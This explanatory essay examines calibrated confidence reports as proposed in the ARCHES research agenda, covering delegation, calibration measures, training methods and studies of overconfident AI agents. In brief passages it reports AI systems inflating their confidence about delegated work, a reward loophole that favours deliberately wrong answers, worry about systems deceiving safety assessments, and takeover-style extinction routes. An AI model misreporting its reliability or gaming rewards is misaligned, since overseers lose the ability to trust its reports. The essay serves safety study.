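# Calibrated confidence reports in ARCHES: helping people judge the AI systems they delegate to

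## What ARCHES proposes and which human error it addresses

A confidence report is an AI system's stated probability that an answer is right, or that an action or a whole task will succeed. The reports are calibrated if these probabilities match how often the system is right or succeeds. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. People who delegate work to AI systems can use calibrated reports to tell which parts are likely to be wrong, since they often cannot check the work themselves.

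In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine 29 research directions for their bearing on human extinction. Calibrated confidence reports are the second. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, and David Krueger at the Université de Montréal. They ask how researchers might steer technical work on AI to improve humanity's chances of surviving it. They do not rank the directions or predict any catastrophe, and they consider how research in each direction could do harm. The section on Direction 2 is about two pages long and contains no experiments.

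### Delegation and its three requirements

Critch and Krueger describe every relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done give responsibility for it to one or more systems. Under this description, their arguments don't depend on whether a system has its own point of view, and the human remains the one who acts and answers for the result. They sort cases by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of systems, into single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi delegation. A company or ministry can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough for a system to model it as one person.

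Direction 2 belongs to single/single delegation, in which one stakeholder delegates to one system. ARCHES describes this as the simplest case and likely to be short-lived, because other people will want some control over any powerful system and other developers will copy it. In a later overview of research areas, Critch called alignment work centred on single/single cases inadequate for existential safety, so in his view even complete success with Direction 2 would achieve only part of what existential safety requires.

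Successful delegation depends on three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. Critch and Krueger give the example of Alice, a CEO who delegates to an employee named Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works and what he can do, she has to explain her wishes in a way he will understand, and she needs to be able to revoke his computer access or fire him if he begins to behave erratically.

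In this scheme, a "comprehension failure" is a person's failure to understand a system. It can happen even when the system runs exactly as its developers built it, if the person expects the wrong thing of it. Correctly expecting a bad system to fail is not a comprehension failure.

### Predicting machines by analogy with people

People can understand one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other person's place, because they share an evolutionary history and much of their upbringing. Critch and Krueger argue that this habit misleads anyone who applies it to AI systems, which differ from people and from one another.

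Their main evidence comes from image recognition. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks that sort the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. For each picture, they looked for one pixel whose change would alter the network's classification. The search began with 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour, and over at most 100 rounds it kept those that raised the network's probability for a chosen wrong class. It succeeded for 68.36% of the pictures, and the networks then gave the wrong class an average confidence of 73.22%.

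Critch and Krueger attribute both figures to a single network with 86% accuracy, but they are averages over three networks. For the network that ARCHES names, the attack had a success rate of 68.71% and the confidence was 79.40%. The pictures also came from a version of the test set, distributed by the competition site Kaggle, that contains blurred, rotated and noisy copies. When Su and colleagues repeated the attack on the original test set, using only pictures that the networks had classified correctly, it succeeded for between 22.60% and 35.20% of them. These results considerably weaken the cited success rate but barely affect the argument, because people looking at the pictures would not expect changing one pixel in 1,024 to make a network mistake a dog for a truck even once.

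Networks fail on inputs unlike their training data, and people find the failures surprising. Critch and Krueger treat the surprise, rather than the failure, as the problem of comprehension, because it means that people's own picture of what a network can do generalises badly. They do not draw a further lesson from the 73%, which is that a system can output a probability without giving anyone a reason to believe it. The 73% is the probability that the networks themselves assigned to the wrong answer, so these systems already produced confidence reports, and the reports were worst where a user most needed a warning. The attack was searching for pixels that raised that probability, however, so the figure is weak evidence about confidence on ordinary pictures.

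People may also misjudge AI systems in everyday use, when no attacker is searching for the worst pixel to change. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing what a language model got right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. The researchers could predict how people generalised, but the models' performance did not match people's expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

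He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested the analogy with people more directly. Their subjects first made choices in economic problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user in the same problems, and earned a bonus for coming close to GPT-4o's average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the subjects' own choices than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions also followed the predictor's own choices. For example, people who liked risk tended to expect the chatbot to choose riskier options. Subjects with more experience of AI predicted no better. When asked to predict other people's choices instead, the subjects projected their own tastes about as strongly but were substantially more accurate, presumably because other people are more like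 them than the chatbot is.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may come closer to what people expect on average. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto a system will last longer, because it arises whenever people with different preferences predict how the same system will respond.

A small model in the same paper shows how the error turns into bad delegation. A person with taste θ faces a problem ω whose details she does not know, and the best action for her is ω + θ. The AI system would take the action ω + b, where b is its bias, so her true expected loss from delegating is E[(b − θ)²]. She believes, however, that it will take the action ω + rb + ρθ, with r and ρ between 0 and 1. An r below 1 means that she underrates the bias, and a ρ above 0 means that she credits the system with some of her own taste. If the bias averages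 out to zero across problems, the two losses are:

- true loss: E[b²] + θ²
- believed loss: r²E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²θ²

If she makes either mistake and the term it affects is not zero, she underestimates her loss from delegating. Suppose θ is 1, the average squared bias is 1, and r and ρ are both one half. She expects to lose 0.5 by delegating but will in fact lose 2. If she would lose 1 by doing the job herself, she delegates and ends up worse off than if the system did not exist. Better AI can also make things worse for her. With an average squared bias of 4, she would have expected to lose 1.25 by delegating, so she would have done the job herself and lost only 1. Reducing the average squared bias from 4 to 1 therefore doubles her loss, because she now delegates.

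She lacks a reliable estimate of the true loss, which a confidence report is meant to supply. But such a report does not perfectly fit the problems that He and colleagues used, because they have no single answer that is correct for everybody. A useful report would have to state the chance that the action suits the particular user, which is harder to score than the chance that a statement is true.

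### What Direction 2 asks for

Critch and Krueger want AI systems whose confidence levels roughly match their success rates, both in answering questions and in choosing good actions. Their example is a database system that assigns probabilities to statements. About 90% of the statements it rates between 89% and 91% should turn out to be true. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of reports. One false statement rated at 90% is little evidence of poor calibration, but 35 false statements in a hundred would be strong evidence that the system is overconfident. Critch and Krueger ask only for a rough match because they suspect that no real system can be perfectly calibrated. They leave the measures and training methods to the machine-learning literature.

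ARCHES describes calibrated confidence reporting as a subproblem of transparency or explainability, its Direction 1. Transparency methods inspect a system's inner workings, and explainability methods show what its decisions depended on. A confidence report reveals much less, since a person who learns that a task has a 60% chance of success does not learn what might go wrong or how to prevent it. But anyone who keeps a record of outcomes can check the number without looking inside the system. Explanations are harder to check. Critch and Krueger mention a method whose plain-language explanations did not always match how the network had reached its decision, and they warn that rewarding explanations for being convincing amounts to training a system to deceive.

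An example with two investment advisers shows how a person can check a stated confidence level. Bob sells Alice an investment that he says has a 99% chance of doubling her money within the year. She then learns that only 65% of his many earlier investments with a claimed chance above 95% doubled, so she stops believing his figures. Charlie also offers her a 99% chance. He has no track record, but Alice learns that he has done almost no market research and knows very little about the investment, so she doesn't believe him either.

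Alice could keep using Bob's tips by reading "above 95%" as "about 65%", since his record tells her how far to discount him. She has no such record for Charlie. She can reject his number because the work behind it is poor, but she can't work out the right one. Someone using a new AI system, or an old one on a new kind of task, is in the same position as Alice with Charlie.

### Before deployment and in operation

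The first use Critch and Krueger propose is in deciding whether to deploy a powerful system at all. They argue that this decision should come with a well-calibrated prediction that the system is aligned, or not prepotent, or both.

ARCHES coined "prepotent" for AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, in a way that no group of humans could then stop or reverse, even if all its members agreed to try. Any of several capabilities might be enough, such as outperforming the world's scientists and engineers at independent research, self-replicating too fast for people to intervene, or persuading nations to cede their resources. CHAI's May 2020 announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”*, described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence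 and likely to arrive before it.

ARCHES uses an unusually narrow definition of "misaligned", under which a prepotent system is misaligned only if the human species could not survive its deployment. It uses this definition because survival is easier to agree on than a definition of what benefits humanity. ARCHES also argues that a prepotent system would probably be misaligned unless people worked hard to prevent it, because human bodies need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, and most large changes to the planet would push conditions outside that range.

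Direction 2 addresses two of the routes to human extinction that ARCHES describes. In type 1b, unrecognized prepotence, the developers do not realise in time that their system is prepotent or will become so after release. In type 1c, unrecognized misalignment, they may know how powerful the system is but wrongly believe that humanity can coexist with it. The first error makes the second more likely, since a team that misjudges what a system can do will base its safety work on false assumptions. Both errors are failures of comprehension, so a method that gave developers accurate probabilities could help. It would do little to stop thieves from releasing a dangerous system or a team from deploying one knowingly, which ARCHES lists as separate types of risk.

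Critch and Krueger say somebody must first define prepotence and misalignment precisely enough for a probability to be meaningful. Charlie's difficulty also applies here, because nobody has a record of past prepotent systems from which to count how often "99% aligned" was correct. Trust in the figure would therefore have to come from the quality of the work behind it, and they also worry about systems that could plan to deceive the assessment.

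The second use is in daily operation. A system could be required to shut down or act conservatively whenever it has low confidence that its decisions are aligned with human interests. This rule would apply without anyone reading the report, and it would be only as reliable as the reported confidence. If the system must stop whenever its confidence drops below 95%, a system with Bob's habits would continue in cases where it succeeds 65% of the time.

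### Help for other directions

Confidence reports would also serve other directions in ARCHES. Direction 10 concerns corrigibility, a system's cooperation with people who want to correct it or switch it off. Well-calibrated uncertainty could help the system recognise when it needs repair or shutdown, and ARCHES cites an off-switch model in which miscalibration produces the opposite result. Direction 11 concerns deference, the practice of leaving certain decisions to humans, and low confidence could trigger closer human oversight.

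Direction 17 is about hierarchies of AI systems with people supervising at each level. Human attention is the scarce resource, and a system that correctly identifies its own uncertainty can ask for feedback where it will help most. Critch and Krueger set a low bar for this, since better calibration brings a marginal gain if it leads to better-than-random choices about which feedback to seek.

Suppose a supervisor has time to check 100 of 1,000 outputs, and 100 of the 1,000 are wrong. If she picks at random, she will catch about ten errors. If she picks the outputs with the lowest confidence and catches fifteen, the reports have helped her, although 85 errors still get through. Only the order of the reports matters here, so even Bob would be useful to her if he gave 99% to his good tips and 96% to his bad ones. The numbers themselves must be right when they are used to decide whether to deploy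 a system or to stop it below a fixed threshold.

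## How a system produces a confidence report and how accurate it is

Researchers measure the discrimination and calibration of confidence reports separately. Discrimination is how well the reports rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and calibration is how closely the reported numbers match how often the system is right. A system can have either one without the other.

### Three measures

Suppose a system reports a probability qᵢ for each of N tasks, and let aᵢ be 1 if task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the reports into groups of similar probability, often ten bands of equal width, and compare each group's average report cₘ with its success rate sₘ. They weight each group by its number of reports, nₘ:

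- ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |sₘ − cₘ|

Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It can be computed from all the pairs that consist of one success and one failure:

- AUROC = share of pairs in which the success has the higher report + ½ × share of pairs in which the reports are equal

An AUROC of 1 means that every success has a higher report than every failure, and 0.5 is chance level. The Brier score depends on both qualities, and lower is better:

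- Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

Three imaginary systems show why calibration alone is not enough. Each attempts the same 100 tasks and succeeds at 50. The flat reporter gives 50% confidence for every task. The sorting reporter gives 90% for 50 tasks, and succeeds at 45 of them, and 10% for the other 50, and succeeds at 5. The inflated reporter divides the tasks in the same way but gives 99% for the first group and 80% for the second.

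| Reporter | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Inflated | 0.395 | 0.90 | 0.339 |

The flat reporter is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between tasks. The sorting reporter has an equally good ECE and a far better AUROC. Pairing each of its successes with each of its failures gives 2,500 pairs. The success has the higher report in 2,025 of them and the same report in 450, so the AUROC is 0.90 when each tie counts as half. The inflated reporter has the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the reports.

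The inflated reporter has a worse Brier score than the flat one. But anyone with a record of its outcomes could convert its reports into the sorting reporter's by reading 99% as 90% and 80% as 10%. Relabelling can't improve the flat reporter, because it gives every task the same number. Poor discrimination is therefore harder to fix than poor calibration, although which fault does more harm depends on what a person uses the reports for.

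### Training a model to report its confidence

In 2020, ARCHES could build on research into classifiers, networks that assign a probability to each label on a fixed list. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) credits Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) with documenting that such networks become less well calibrated with scale and training.

Language models also compute probabilities, but these are for the next piece of text and don't translate directly into the chance that an answer is right, partly because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Researchers can instead sample many answers and count how often they agree, or train a second model to predict the first model's errors. The simplest method is to prompt the model to write its confidence as a number next to its answer, and the results below use this method.

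The usual training for reasoning models makes these numbers worse. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the stated confidence also counts. In their method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and receives

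- reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The subtracted part is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns most by stating the true probability. A way of scoring probabilities with this property is a proper scoring rule. For example, if the true chance is 0.7, a report of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and a report of 1 earns 0.40. Since p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

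The reward needs the correctness term because, under the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues point out that some earlier training methods have this loophole. They also show that adding the correctness term closes it only if the scoring rule is bounded, meaning that its penalty has a limit. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Under correctness plus the logarithmic score, an answer with a 0.5 chance of being correct and an accurate confidence report earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, earns 0, so training would favour wrong answers to hard questions. Under RLCR, the same accurate report of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average.

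Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had reason to be unsure. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% correctly, with an ECE of 0.03. The model trained with the ordinary reward answered 63.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

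On six datasets the model had not trained on, the average ECE was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar questions, but the error was still seven times as large as on familiar ones. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

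*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the method with three small models trained on mathematical problems. On other kinds of question, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.48–0.53 to 0.20–0.28. However, one of the three, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, solved only 52.1% of the mathematical problems after RLCR, compared with 59.5% after ordinary training. The best possible policy provably loses no accuracy, but a real training run may not find it.

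Lee and Lee's own method makes the model report its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a gap between the two numbers when the answer is correct, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the ECE on unfamiliar questions to between 0.16 and 0.19. But the penalties mean the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the true chance of being correct is 0.7, the model earns the most reward by reporting about 0.58. Lowering reported confidence helps while models are overconfident, but it would make reports that were already accurate too low.

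Models can also learn to report from examples. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, converted how much the answers agreed into a success rate, and trained the model to write that number. On new school mathematics problems, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. After training on three subjects together, its ECE fell less on unfamiliar subjects, from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. On questions about common misconceptions, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18, even though discrimination improved. Both ways of training therefore work best on tasks like those used in training, and a person who delegates a new kind of task is still partly in Alice's position with Charlie, who had no track record.

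### Scoring each step of an agent's work

An agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Someone supervising an agent wants to know early whether the attempt will fail. Hathidara trained agents to report, at every step, the chance that the whole attempt will succeed.

In this method, the agent attempts each task six times, and every step is labeled with the final outcome of its attempt. A step with confidence c earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², or one minus the Brier score, where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Hathidara does not score the correctness of each step separately, because several actions may lead to the goal.

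The main test used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Under four versions of the reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still succeeded in about 20% of attempts. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% would have an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, so by this measure they were at best slightly better than an agent that always gave the same report.

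The first three steps of each attempt give better evidence that the agent learned something about particular tasks. For these steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then compared only attempts at the same task, to remove the effect of task difficulty. The early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and no version of the reward met the standard Hathidara had set in advance. The test was weak because each before-and-after comparison used at most 13 tasks. In a second text environment, TextWorld, the agent did become better at telling its good attempts from its bad ones in the first few steps, so the skill may be learnable. In ALFWorld, the reports would help a person decide which tasks to hand over, but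 would help much less in deciding whether to interrupt a particular attempt.

### Reports on delegated work without special training

Most people who delegate work today use models that somebody else has trained, and can only ask them for a numerical confidence estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested how accurate such estimates are on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software, averaging 107 lines across four files. After one agent had attempted a task, a second agent built on the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success.

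| Model | Actual success | Stated before the work | Stated after | Stated after a search for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were severely overconfident, and their reports did little to distinguish good work from bad. Estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it, although the agent making them had less information. With 100 tasks, the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewing agent from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent estimating beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk. The reviewing agent gave 82% after reading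 the code, which failed.

Claude Opus 4.5 was also asked to estimate its chance of success partway through the work. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The decline was nearly the same for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so it gave a supervisor hardly any warning of failure.

Telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate lowered the ECE for every model, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude and Gemini, confidence dropped more on failed work than on successful work, which suggests that the agent found real bugs, although with so few tasks this could be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence dropped equally on both, so the instruction only made the agent more pessimistic overall.

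Simple rescaling did much better for GPT-5.2-Codex. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates, and cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Alice could do the same with Bob's investment tips once she knew his record. But rescaling keeps the reports in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The result is close to a flat reporter that gives about 35% to everything, so a supervisor cannot use it to decide which piece of code to check.

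In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut got confidence reports by asking the model that would do the task. In the first of three experiments, models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying. All of them were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models gave more accurate estimates only within the Claude family.

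The second experiment attached money to the estimates. A model was offered nine work contracts in turn, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 if it succeeded at an accepted task and lost $1 if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

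GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates as the failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. Given these inflated estimates, the models' decisions to accept or decline were approximately rational. This suggests that the confidence a system reports is related to what it does, which is important for rules that make a system stop when its confidence is low.

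In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave an estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during the work, but they had a separate agent judge a record of it, and their tasks and most of their models were different. In Barkan and colleagues' test, models with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

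More recent agents are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary had models estimate their chances of success before attempting tasks on a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its chances by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another, and two small models overestimated theirs by between 22 and 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Even GLM-5.2's reports were of limited value. Its Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21, and it would have scored 0.20 or better by always reporting its average success rate of 73%.

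*Last Step Matters* (August 2026) reports a larger gap for agents halfway through long tasks. Their confidence averaged 77%, but their success rate was 31%. Confidence at the last step was better calibrated but still too high, and a warning that late saves little work.

### How newer models do on questions

Models report their confidence more accurately on single questions than on long pieces of work. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) listed an ECE of 0.07 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.20 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.10. Reporting 76% confidence on every question would have scored 0.18, so the model's confidence also tended to be higher when its answers were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.14 on this benchmark but 0.37 when it reviewed finished code in a study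 by Kaddour and colleagues. A good result on single questions is therefore poor evidence of how accurately the same model will report on delegated work.

Current models also differ widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) covers questions that agents answer by gathering evidence. When Claude Fable 5 reported confidence of 90% or more, its reports averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence in this range for almost all of its answers, averaging 98.5%, and was right 83% of the time. Fable 5 was less reliable just below that range, where it reported 86% on average and got 13 of 20 answers right.

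In October 2026, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found that all eight models it covered were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that involve images. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11. The gap between confidence and accuracy reached 60 points for other models.

On some judgments, a model's reported confidence is almost unrelated to whether it is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) reports the correlation between confidence and correctness when models guessed which text had a teenage author. It was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

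The numbers were more useful when the task was to name an author. In *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who had written it. When Claude Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. Ratings of how well a model knew an author, made without seeing the text, were also informative. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, and of less than 2% of texts by authors it had rated as unknown.

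## What people do with a confidence report

Critch and Krueger assume that a person who receives an accurate confidence report will make better decisions about relying on a system. A simple model shows how much such a report can help someone who uses it perfectly, but in experiments people often use these reports much less effectively.

### When delegation pays

Suppose a person gains r if a task succeeds and nothing if it fails. Doing the task herself costs e in time and effort and always succeeds, so she ends up with r − e. Delegating costs c, for instance for writing instructions and paying for the system, and succeeds with probability p, so she can expect pr − c. Delegation is the better choice when pr − c is greater than r − e, which rearranges to:

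- delegate if p > 1 − (e − c)/r

If r is 10, e is 4 and c is 1, the threshold is 0.7. It rises with the value of success, r, and would be 0.97 if r were 100 and the costs stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in its most confident answers would exceed 0.97, but those answers were right too rarely to justify delegating.

The rule also puts a value on the three imaginary reporters from the previous section, each of which succeeds at 50 of 100 tasks.

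| What she relies on | Tasks delegated | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 600 |
| Flat reporter | 0 | 600 |
| Sorting reporter | 50 | 700 |
| Inflated reporter, believed | 100 | 400 |
| Inflated reporter, discounted | 50 | 700 |

She earns 6 on every task she does herself. The flat reporter's 50% is below the threshold, so its perfect calibration gains her nothing. With the sorting reporter, she delegates the 50 tasks rated at 90%. Of these, 45 succeed, which earns her 450 − 50 = 400, and she earns another 300 on the tasks she keeps, for a total of 700. The inflated reporter rates every task at 99% or 80%, so if she believes it, she delegates all 100 and earns 500 − 100 = 400, a third less than the 600 she would earn without AI.

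If she learns to read 80% as 10%, she can earn 700 from the inflated reporter too, but she earns less while she is learning. Each task she delegates from the 80% group earns her nothing on average, instead of 6. If she needs ten such tasks to see the pattern, she finishes with 640.

The rule assumes she always succeeds when she does the work herself. If her own chance of success is h, the threshold becomes h − (e − c)/r, and with h at 0.5 it falls from 0.7 to 0.2. An h of about 0.5 is realistic. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online, on questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two by their calibrated confidence gave 69.3%, only 0.4 points better than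 the AI alone.

One reason was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people working without help got 28.4% right and the AI got 37.7% right. A report of low confidence is therefore a reason to take the work back only if the person is likely to do better. Specialists might do better, but the participants in this study were not specialists.

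### Learning to discount the reports

With the inflated reporter, the difference between 400 and 700 depends on whether the person learns to discount what it reports. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that most people can do this under favourable conditions. Its 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence scores meant. Each participant saw one of four kinds of score for 50 trials.

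| Kind of confidence score | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI is wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with an overconfident AI ended up judging it as well as people with standard scores did. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of participants who saw them did not learn (they got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right), compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

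Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's confidence c into her own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

- log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her general trust in the AI and w is how strongly she responds to differences in its confidence. After each trial, she adjusts both according to the gap between v and the outcome. At the start, people took a 50% report to mean about 65%. By the end, people with the overconfident AI had an average b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8. With those values, they would take a 50% report to mean 13% and a 90% report to mean about 99%, which is the kind of correction an overconfident AI requires. People who failed to learn how to use reversed scores ended with a w of about zero, so they ignored the scores instead of reversing them.

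These conditions were unusually favorable. Participants did one simple task for about nine minutes, with immediate feedback and no opportunity to form a judgment of their own. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of trials correctly, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. The reports on coding work that Kaddour and colleagues collected were far less informative. They barely distinguished correct work from incorrect work, so experience with them can't teach a person to tell the two apart.

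Feedback is also scarcer in real delegation. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), the user must delegate to see whether the AI succeeds. If the system is overconfident, she delegates too much and sees the failures, but if it is underconfident, she does the work herself and may never discover that the reports were too low.

People may also apply what they have learned about an AI on one task to other tasks where it doesn't hold. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 participants three tasks with the same simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants answered themselves or delegated to the AI, saw the correct answer, then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

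Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task also started the next about 3 points higher. This carry-over was a poor guide here, though success at one task can be evidence about another. People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate, and less when they felt sure of themselves. This AI gave no confidence reports, so the experiment shows how slowly people learn from outcomes alone. Reports that were accurate for each task might help with this problem.

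### Whether the numbers change decisions

Better calibration may have little effect on what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay and said how likely they were to approve the loan. Each person saw 20 cases and their outcomes.

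Recalibrating the models cut their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. The correlation between predictions and people's decisions hardly changed, and neither did people's reported trust. However, the original models were already fairly well calibrated, and 20 cases would give people little chance to notice the improvement.

A different adjustment did bring decisions closer to the predictions in both settings. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In the formula Nizri and colleagues used, people act on a stated 80% as if it were about 68%, so with a delegation threshold of 70% they would keep a task they should delegate. Nizri and colleagues changed the calibrated probabilities to cancel this distortion. But the changed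 probabilities are too extreme to match the outcomes, so they are no longer calibrated in the sense that ARCHES intends. The experiments also measured how closely people followed the predictions, not how well they decided.

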